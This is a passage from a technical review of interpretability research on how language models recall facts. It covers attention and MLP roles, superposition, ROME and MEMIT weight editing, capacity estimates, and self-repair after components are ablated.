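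Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, give this combining step a larger role. They traced 889 single-step queries in Llama2-7B, such as "Mozart's mother is" (Maria). The position of "Mozart's" comes before the relation word, so the vectors there can't reflect whether that word is "mother" or "father", and they barely distinguished "Maria" from "Leopold", his father, at any layer. At the relation and last positions, the difference between the two names' logits rose sharply after about layer 19 or 20. Yu and colleagues conclude that deeper MLP and attention layers at these positions store knowledge of the form "Mozart's features and mother give Maria". Their measurements show that much of the preference for "Maria" arises after the model has processed the relation. They don't rule out a sum, however, because a component that responds to "mother" by raising women's names in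 general would also favour "Maria" over "Leopold".

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give stronger evidence that the relation controls what heads read. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they picked out the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, compared with when only the year in the prompt changed. Removing what these heads carried from the subject to the last position changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts. Removing equally large contributions from random heads in the same layers changed it in only 8% to 12%. In these models, at least, the heads that read the subject don't work independently of the question.

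### A test of additivity on dated facts

Niwa and colleagues mainly studied facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should lead to "Real Madrid", but with "In 2020" it should lead to "Juventus". They found two routes by which the year affects the answer. Information about the year can move to the subject tokens in the early to middle layers, which makes the subject's vector specific to that year. It can also move directly to the last position from the middle layers onwards.

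To see how the routes combine, the team blocked all attention to the year except from the subject tokens, the last position or both. They measured how much each arrangement increased the right answer's lead over an answer for another year, relative to blocking the year completely. If the routes are additive, the gains should satisfy

$$G_{\text{subject}} + G_{\text{direct}} = G_{\text{both}}$$

The sum of the separate gains matched the joint gain to within 5% in three models. In the fourth, the sum was 7% smaller, a statistically significant difference. This is a harder test than adding up direct effects, which must sum to the logit by definition. Here all the later components could respond to the blocked attention, so the gains did not have to add up.

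Both routes helped in 73% to 82% of the queries where at least one did. This doesn't make them redundant, since a route can increase the right answer's lead without being enough to put it first. The route through the subject provided 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about who held which office, but only 20% to 46% for questions about athletes' teams. The experiment used one English prompt format and covered two routes for the year, not the subject and relation heads found in Pythia. It supports the broader idea that separate streams of evidence add up, but we can learn less from it about the particular mechanisms.

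### How attention and MLPs divide the work

The attention knockout experiments described earlier showed that attention moves subject and relation information to the last position. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports the same for layers 10 to 20, with both English and non-English prompts.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, measured how clearly the attention heads' outputs identify the relation. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each. Given the separate outputs of the heads at the position just before the answer, the classifiers were correct about 90% of the time in all four models. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifiers were given only what the heads read from the subject's last token, so other words supplied much of the information about the relation. For some relations the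 classifier relied on a few heads, while for others the signal was spread over many. These results show what information a classifier can use, but the model itself may use it differently.

The role of the MLPs at the last position is more disputed. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, they mostly promote a whole class of answers. But *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several correct answers, finds that the late MLPs at this position strongly influence the prediction and may use information from attention to promote particular answers.

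Niwa and colleagues took what attention carries from "2010" to the last position and inserted it into a run with a different year. This restored 37% to 49% of the difference in preference between the two runs, but at most 1% when they held the MLP outputs at the last position fixed. Attention had brought the year to that position, and the MLPs there were needed to turn it into a preference for one answer.

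The last MLP layer may be a special case. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, studied this layer in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. For each of 160 factual prompts, he added up the outputs of the layer's neurons, strongest first, to see whether they produced the answer. The right token reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly where the context left little choice, as with "second" after "300,000 km per". For the prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that the layer mainly strengthens or weakens candidates that attention has already supplied, and doesn't retrieve facts itself.

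Balogh also applied a method that Dai and colleagues used in 2022 to identify "knowledge neurons", which supposedly store particular facts. In this layer, it selected many of the same neurons for nearly every fact. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, when it should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact. Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a different type of model, so their result may still hold for it. Balogh found no comparable routing structure in the other 11 layers and accepts that middle-layer MLPs can promote correct answers, so his result is compatible with earlier MLPs storing facts.

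Even that idea fits Qwen models less well, because they rely more on early attention layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* looked for a design feature that would explain the difference from LLaMA models. The number of attention heads showed no consistent relationship with where recall takes place. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, doesn't explain the difference either, because both families use it.

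## Many facts in the same weights

Each fact we have followed so far involves many parts of a model, and a single weight also helps to store many facts. People often call both properties "distributed", but neither implies the other. A model could store the Colosseum's country in three neurons, in three different layers, that store nothing else. The fact would then use many weights without sharing any of them. Or one matrix could store a thousand facts, each using every weight in it, with no other part of the model storing any of them. The two properties cause different kinds of failure when a model is edited.

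### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in Italy, that a model represents as a direction in its activations. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. Others had suggested the idea before, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave what they believe is its first unambiguous demonstration in neural networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

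The simplest example with a triangle has three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of its direction with the current vector. The dot products between the three directions form what *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix:

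$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If only feature 1 is active, the vector is $w_1$ and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, removing the interference. If features 1 and 2 are both active, their readings are ½ instead of 1. If all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active and so seldom occur together.

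Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features in this way and recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can fit many more features. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

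### A weight matrix as a memory

Superposition describes how features share the dimensions of an activation vector. To explain how facts share weights, Meng and colleagues described the second matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory, a model from the 1970s. In the key-value reading described earlier, every neuron has its own key. Here the key $k_i$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject such as "Colosseum" produces, and the value $v_i$ is the whole vector that the layer should output in response.

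The simplest such memory adds up one outer product per fact:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the sum over all facts of the $a$-th number in $v_i$ times the $b$-th number in $k_i$. Each fact can therefore affect every entry, and each entry can serve every fact. Given the key $k_j$, the memory returns

$$W k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

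If the keys have length 1 and are orthogonal, the second term vanishes and recall is exact. Otherwise the output also contains a little of every value whose key overlaps with $k_j$. This unwanted part is called crosstalk.

A better way to fill the matrix than plain addition is to choose $W$ to minimise the squared error $\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2$. This makes recall exact even when keys overlap, as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. With more keys than dimensions, at least one key always is, so some error usually remains.

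### Changing one value

The single-layer edits mentioned earlier use Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Suppose we want to edit a model so that it places the Colosseum in Spain. Meng and colleagues compute the key for the Colosseum, $k_*$, by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of "Colosseum" over texts with different random openings. The new value, $v_*$, must preserve everything else the layer contributes about the Colosseum, so they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Spain" but barely changes how it continues "The Colosseum is a".

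The edit should store the new pair exactly and disturb the old pairs as little as possible. With the old keys as the columns of $K$ and the old values as the columns of $V$, the problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Using a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

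$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the least-squares solution for the old pairs, which means $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Subtracting this and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving for $\hat{W}$ and applying the constraint then gives the update:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

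The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single outer product. Nobody can read the old keys out of a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, up to a constant factor, from neuron activations on Wikipedia text.

Multiplying the change by any other key $k$ shows what happens to the rest of the memory:

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

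Every output moves in the same direction, from the Colosseum's old value towards its new one. The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$ and determines how far the output moves.

For an example with invented numbers, let keys have two dimensions and let the outputs be scores for Italy and Spain. Suppose the layer stores many other keys spread evenly in all directions, so that $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the fraction reduces to $k \cdot k_*$ for keys of length 1. The edit is

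$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Subject | Key | Overlap with Colosseum | Italy, Spain before | Italy, Spain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Pantheon | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Uffizi | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

The edit that placed the Colosseum in Spain unintentionally placed the Pantheon there too. The factor $C^{-1}$ is meant to limit such side effects. If the matrix had stored only these two facts, the factor would have cancelled the overlap between their keys and left the Pantheon's output unchanged. When a matrix stores many facts, the update can keep the total error small, but it generally can't leave the output for every other key unchanged.

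### Why MEMIT spreads an edit

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, differs from ROME in two ways. First, it inserts all the new pairs at once. If $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ the differences between the new values and the layer's current outputs, the change to a layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

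This update balances errors on the new values against errors on the old facts, so the memory need not return the new values exactly. The scale of $C$ sets the weight of the old facts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) points out that this derivation also assumes that the pretrained weights are a least-squares solution.

Second, MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing implicated MLP layers 3 to 8, all of which add to the same residual stream. MEMIT first finds the change the residual stream needs at layer 8 to convey the new fact. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. It recomputes the activations after each step because editing one layer alters the keys that later layers receive.

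The team spread the edit across six layers because earlier work had found smaller parameter changes to be more robust. Splitting a change into six equal parts cuts its total squared size to a sixth. But if the model is treated as linear, spreading the edit doesn't remove crosstalk. If the Pantheon's key overlapped with the Colosseum's by 0.6 in all six layers, the small shifts would add up to the same shift as a single large edit. Spreading would help more if the overlaps differed between layers, or if several small changes disrupted the non-linear parts of the model less than one big change.

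"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" compared ways of inserting 10,000 real facts into GPT-J and also tested the model on unrelated facts. The unedited model answered 27.0% of the unrelated questions correctly. After editing with MEMIT, it answered 26.6% of them correctly and gave the desired answer for 96.7% of the edits. ROME, applied to one fact after another, left only 0.9% of the unrelated answers correct, and only 21.0% of its edits succeeded. These figures don't show how much spreading the edits across layers helped, because MEMIT also solved for all the facts together. Fine-tuning, which also optimised for all the facts at once, reached 69.6% on the edits and 24.1% on the unrelated facts.

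### Damage to other facts, and survival of the edited one

Overlapping keys are a good explanation for why edits damage facts that nobody meant to change. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives mathematically that repeated edits interfere with both original and previously edited facts, and that the amount of interference depends on the overlap. The paper reports such overlap in all the language models it examined. The measured overlaps centred on zero with heavy tails, which suggests that most pairs of facts hardly interact while a few interact strongly. The paper calls superposition "the fundamental reason" for the failure of repeated editing. That seems too strong to me as a general claim about editing, since the derivation depends on the same linear model of a layer and edits can also fail in ways that model leaves out.

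One of these is the survival of the old fact. ROME's constraint makes the edited matrix return $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly, however crowded the memory is. A later edit to another fact could disturb this output, but it would push it towards that edit's new object, not particularly towards Italy. For the old answer to survive, something must bypass the edited pair. Another layer might still supply "Italy", or a different wording might produce a different key for the Colosseum. If that second key overlapped with $k_*$ by only 0.3 and originally returned (1, 0), it would now return (0.7, 0.3), and Italy would still be the stronger answer. The old fact would survive because the keys overlap too little, unlike the Pantheon error, which came from too much overlap.

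### How many facts fit

The amount of crosstalk in a model depends on how many facts its weights store. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that overlap greatly increases the capacity of a linear memory. A $d \times d$ matrix can store only $d$ facts with orthogonal keys, but close to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, with random keys and output directions.

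A rough calculation explains the difference. Two random directions of length 1 have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The right answer scores about 1. Nearly every other fact adds about $1/\sqrt{d} \times 1/\sqrt{d} = 1/d$ to the score of a given wrong answer, with a random sign, so $N$ facts together add about $\sqrt{N}/d$. As long as $N$ is well below $d^2$, the right answer still has the highest score. The crosstalk only has to be smaller than the right answer's lead, so the memory can return the right answer without reproducing its value exactly.

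The linear result assumes that no two keys share an answer, but different landmarks can be in the same country. If many keys share an answer, the capacity may fall to about $d$. But Nichani and colleagues also show that an MLP can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of parameters, and that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention or the MLP weights. The difference between Qwen and LLaMA models described earlier is therefore compatible with the theory.

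Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on synthetic biographies, whose information content they could calculate. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and even models without MLP layers came close to this. After 100 exposures, a GPT-2 model stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8-bit numbers did not reduce capacity, so they infer that knowledge must be packed very compactly across all layers.

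Picking one country out of 200 takes just under 8 bits, the capacity of about four parameters, yet the outer product for one fact can change every number in a matrix. High capacity is therefore consistent with many facts sharing the same weights. It is little evidence for or against redundancy, because the method counts only distinct information, so a second copy of a fact adds nothing to the total.

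Later measurements mostly stay within the same range. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random triples and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, counting all parameters. The width needed to memorise all the triples grew only with the logarithm of their number, and at the largest size, 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table were enough. But each entity had its own token, so the embedding table grew with the dataset and eventually held 99% of all parameters. This suggests that a model may keep much of its knowledge in its embeddings if the task allows it, though this is harder with real names, which often span several tokens.

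### Taking the weights apart

Even if a matrix is a sum of outer products, the matrix alone doesn't determine those products, so it isn't enough to find the product for the Colosseum and remove it. If $V$ and $K$ hold the values and keys as columns, then $W = VK^\top$, but $(VQ)(KQ)^\top$ gives the same $W$ for any rotation matrix $Q$. A method for splitting weights into meaningful parts therefore also needs information about how the model uses them.

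Parameter decomposition gets this information from the model's behaviour on data. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any one input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended this approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, and allowed more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns so that the pieces could overlap. They trained the pieces so that removing any combination of those not needed on a given input would barely change the model's output. During training, an adversary searched for the most harmful removals.

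Many of the resulting pieces were interpretable. In attention layers they typically spanned several heads, which is a reason to doubt that a single head is the natural unit of storage. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece as reading one direction and writing another, much like a key and a value, with a function that determines when the piece is active.

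This is still some way from removing a chosen fact. The two circuits that Bushnaq and colleagues traced in detail concern gendered pronouns and closing brackets, which are general patterns of language. A piece that can be removed on one input may also be necessary on others, so deleting it permanently may not be safe. For example, a piece that writes "Italy" for every Italian landmark could be easy to interpret, but deleting it to remove the Colosseum's location would also remove the locations of the Pantheon and the Uffizi.

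## How models compensate when a component is removed

Removing part of a model can do less damage than its contribution to the answer suggests, because later components may make up for some of the loss. Researchers first noticed this self-repair in a task that does not involve stored facts.

### Backup heads in a copying task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task they called indirect object identification. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Both names are in the prompt, so the model only has to copy the right one and needs no knowledge about Mary or John. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the other name by 3.56 on average. The right name had the higher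 logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

The team traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of them, the Name Mover Heads, attend mainly to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name there. To check that they hadn't missed any such heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once using mean ablation, with averages taken from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The replacement therefore still indicated that a name should follow, but not which one. To their surprise, the right name's lead fell by only 5%.

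They then measured the direct effects of the other heads again, with the three Name Movers still removed. Heads that had contributed only slightly were now the main contributors. The team selected eight of these, using what they call an arbitrary cut-off, and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. Only four closely resembled the originals. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two attended mainly to "John". Rushing and Nanda (2024) also point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that backup heads sometimes copy names in more general text when nothing has been removed, so "backup" describes only their role in this task.

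Two Negative Name Mover Heads contributed to the recovery alongside the backups. In the intact model, these heads lower the score of the name they attend to. After the knockout they lowered it less, and one even began to raise it. Such heads are counterweights, components that oppose a signal in the intact model and oppose it less when the signal disappears. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is generally the release of a counterweight.

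Backup heads also make it hard to tell whether an explanation of a model is complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside the 26-head circuit, the model kept 87% of its original lead, but a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well. They therefore proposed a stricter test, in which the circuit and the whole model must still behave alike after losing the same heads. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart. The circuit thus still misses part of how the model responds to losing heads.

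### The Hydra effect in factual recall

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation when a model recalls stored facts. They tested a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, based on the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. Their 1,209 prompts came from CounterFact and were built from facts such as (Honus Wagner, professionally plays the sport of, baseball). Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 Small learned to cope with missing parts because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla-type model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

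For each prompt, the team used resample ablation to remove one whole attention or MLP layer at a time at the last position. They then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the intact model's top-ranked answer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers that lowered the answer's logit in the intact model lowered it less after the ablation.

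If removing a component leaves the logit unchanged, there are two quite different possible reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ comes from an early component and $f$ from a later one. In the intact model $x$ has some value $u$, and ablation sets it to 0. Either of these rules for $f$ makes the total effect zero:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

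With erasure, $y$ is 0 in both runs, because the later component cancels whatever the early one contributes. With self-repair, $y$ is $u$ in both runs, because the later component supplies the missing value. (This sense of "self-repair" is narrower than this report's, which also covers a reduction in erasure.) Real layers usually fall between these two cases.

To measure the whole response, the team added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers, which is the sum in the earlier formula for the total effect. They called this sum the compensatory effect, written here as $\text{CE}_c$ for an ablated layer $c$. If we ignore the final rescaling, ablating the layer changes the logit by $-D_c + \text{CE}_c$, where $D_c$ is the layer's direct effect. The model loses the layer's full contribution when $\text{CE}_c$ is zero and none of it when $\text{CE}_c$ equals $D_c$.

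For each attention layer, the team fitted a straight line to the compensatory effect as a function of the direct effect, with one point per prompt. If the line has slope $s$ and passes close to the origin, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -(1 - s)\,D_c$$

The slope measures how much of the lost contribution the later layers make up, and the quality of the fit measures how consistently they do so. Compensation was most consistent at layer 23, where the fit explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the repair at those layers was typically incomplete. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, McGrath and colleagues estimate that it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

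The source of the compensation changed with depth. When the team removed earlier layers, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably more. By layer 22, the MLPs' response predicted the total compensation better, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that erased less. Layer 23, which had the best fit, therefore does not show one attention layer taking over from another, the idea behind the name "Hydra effect".

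This relationship between direct and compensatory effects did not hold throughout the network. Removing early layers often had a large total effect, but these layers had almost no direct effect to compensate for. The last layers had few or no later layers that could compensate for their removal. The team also removed layers only at the last position, whereas MLP layers enrich a subject such as "Honus Wagner" at the subject's own tokens. Their experiment therefore shows that the model can partly replace a lost contribution at the position where it forms the answer, but did not test whether the model could still find the sport if the layers that supply it to the subject's vector failed.

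Besides affecting the logit, an attention layer may write other features that later components use. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later layers that restore the logit also replace these features. They suggest that ablating several layers together could settle this.

### Why ablation understates importance

A component with a strong direct effect can look unimportant under ablation if the model compensates for its loss. Suppose layer A adds 4 to the logit for "baseball" and layer B adds 2. If later layers make up 70% of the loss of A but none of the loss of B, removing A lowers the logit by 1.2 and removing B lowers it by 2. B would then look more important than A under ablation, even though A contributes twice as much in the intact model.

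McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the effect of ablation. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. The team warns that removing the more important components may disrupt the network least, in which case ablation would be most misleading about the components that researchers most want to find.

The direct effect is an incomplete measure of a component's importance because it leaves out everything the component does through later components. The total effect includes compensation, so it is the right quantity for predicting what a model will lose when someone deletes a layer, but it can be badly misleading when used to explain which layers produce the answer in an ordinary run.

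Automated methods for finding circuits often remove components one at a time and discard those whose removal does little harm. Compensation makes these methods underestimate a component's importance, but it is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some information. Rushing and Nanda add that such a method only has to determine whether a component belongs to the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate often won't change the result, though it may in borderline cases. Finding the components that compensate requires a further step, such as conditional co-ablation, which removes a second component while the first is already missing.

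### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a small part of what language models process. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single attention heads, again with resample ablation, while models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families processed ordinary text. The text came from The Pile, the collection on which the Pythia models were trained, and they used 1 million tokens of it for most models. They define self-repair as

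$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta D_{\text{head}}$$

where both changes concern the correct next token. For the head in the earlier example, which adds 4 to the logit but whose removal lowers it by only 1.5, self-repair is therefore 2.5. A negative result for a head that normally helps means that later components performed worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not study it further.

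A single head matters only for a small share of tokens, so the measurements average over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. In all the model families, later components made up for part of the lost effect of many heads in the later layers, but removing these heads still did some harm overall. In Pythia-1B, even some heads in the last layer showed self-repair. No attention or MLP layer comes after them, so only the final rescaling step could have compensated.

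The amount of self-repair varies widely from token to token, which the averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed clear self-repair on average, but on some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. Another head, head 14 in layer 20, had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect had no clear relationship to how much the model's prediction weakened when they removed the head.

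Rushing and Nanda had suspected that ablating whole layers was too drastic and that single heads would behave more regularly, but the heads did not. Their results rule out any simple rule such as 70% repair for all late heads. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues report is a reasonable summary for the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt, but a poor guide to the effect of removing a particular head from another model. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair hard to express as a percentage, because dividing by a small direct effect can give enormous values.

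Some heads may not benefit from self-repair. Rushing and Nanda mention induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and heads that attend to the previous token, but call this evidence anecdotal. Self-repair may also depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger Pythia models restored a smaller share of a comparable loss on the task with Mary and John.

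The evidence for self-repair is broad, but only part of it concerns facts. Most words in The Pile don't require a model to recall a fact about a named subject. Rushing and Nanda also measured only direct effects on the next token, and a head that helps by preparing information for later heads could have a very different capacity for repair.

### Recovery from a damaged prompt, and relearning

A model can also give the right answer when the prompt is damaged and the network is intact. Garg and Beck (*Spontaneous Context Restoration*, 2026) call this context restoration and describe it as "related but distinct" from compensation after an internal ablation. They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words in the prompts, or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left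 the answer choices or the answer intact.

They also trained two small transformers without MLP layers on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The larger one could still predict the next number about half the time when 40% of the earlier numbers were wrong. This is possible because the rule can be inferred from the correct ones. This redundancy is in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model stores anything more than once. The reading task has the same limitation, because the passage contains the answer.

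Garg and Beck copied values from a run with the undamaged prompt into the run with the damaged one to see where the recovery takes place. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, copying a value at a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as copying one at an undamaged position. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at undamaged positions had the greater effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the last position. The five language models showed a similar shift, at a depth that depended on the task.

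One of their experiments damaged both the sequences and the attention heads. In the larger of the small models, they made four, six or all eight heads of one layer attend equally to every available position, so the heads could no longer select particular numbers. Accuracy on damaged sequences stayed close to its previous level. This suggests that recovery doesn't depend on one set of heads in one layer, but the figure is an average over the layers they tested, which could hide a layer that matters a great deal.

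Relearning differs from both because it changes the weights. A model relearns when further training restores knowledge or an ability that someone removed. Training that makes an intact model more robust is not relearning. For example, Garg and Beck took the larger of their small models, which was intact, and trained it further on sequences with half the numbers damaged. It could then tolerate damage to 90% of the numbers instead of 40% at the same accuracy.

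Self-repair needs no training. Later components respond within the same run, using their existing weights, and return to their usual behaviour when the ablation ends. Permanently setting a head's output weights to zero gives later components the same input as zero ablation on every prompt, and they may compensate each time. So if a deleted fact reappears on the next prompt, the model hasn't relearned it. If the fact returns only after further training, self-repair alone doesn't explain the return, though the training may have strengthened something that the deletion left behind.

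## What causes self-repair, and whether it weakens with scale

Rushing and Nanda found that the final rescaling step also contributes to self-repair, although they had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it. Later components can contribute in at least two ways, by opposing the answer less or by supporting it more.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

Suppose the right token has logit $\ell$ and someone removes a last-layer head with direct effect $D$, so that only the rescaling can respond. If the size of the final vector $z$ changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the new logit is

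$$\ell' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\ell - D)$$

With $\ell = 12$ and $D = 1$, we would expect the logit to fall to 11. But if the vector also shrinks by about 2%, so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$, the logit falls only to 11.22, because rescaling makes up 0.22 of the loss.

The vector tends to shrink because components that promote the same token often write in similar directions, so removing one of them shortens the sum. Rushing and Nanda studied a head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ was above 1 for 91% of them with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been promoting that token.

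Across models, they estimate that the effect of rescaling averages around 30% of a head's direct effect. They limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% before averaging, to keep extreme values from dominating, and treat the result as only a rough indication. The same average could also arise if rescaling exceeded the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the others. Their paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

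Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor (leaving aside constant terms), so it can't change their order. If removing a head has put "France" above "Italy", rescaling alone can't reverse that.

### Anti-erasure and copy suppression

Suppose a head adds $x$ to the logit for "Italy" and a later neuron partly erases this by subtracting $0.7x$, so together they contribute $0.3x$. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the measured self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It occurs only if the neuron's subtraction depends on the head's output. If a third component caused both contributions, the neuron would keep subtracting after the head was removed.

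The Hydra experiment had already found erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons by ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that layer compensated most, the neuron that compensated most usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole almost always raised that logit.

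A few neurons can account for much of this self-repair. When the team ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The team also suspects that roughly 40% of the neurons in such a layer change slightly and that these changes largely cancel out, so anti-erasure by a few neurons is only part of what happens.

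Attention heads can also oppose an answer. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier occurrence of the word that the model is about to predict, and lowers that word's logit. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues identified one in GPT-2 Small, which is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads described earlier. They also found that such heads attend about equally to both names when the signal from the heads that retrieve the name is removed. The copy-suppression heads then reduce the correct name's lead over the other name by less.

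Copy suppression only acts on a token that already appears in the prompt, as "Mary" does in the prompt about Mary and John. "The Colosseum is in the country of" doesn't contain "Italy", so erasure by MLP neurons is probably the more relevant form of opposition for facts recalled from the weights.

### Backup heads

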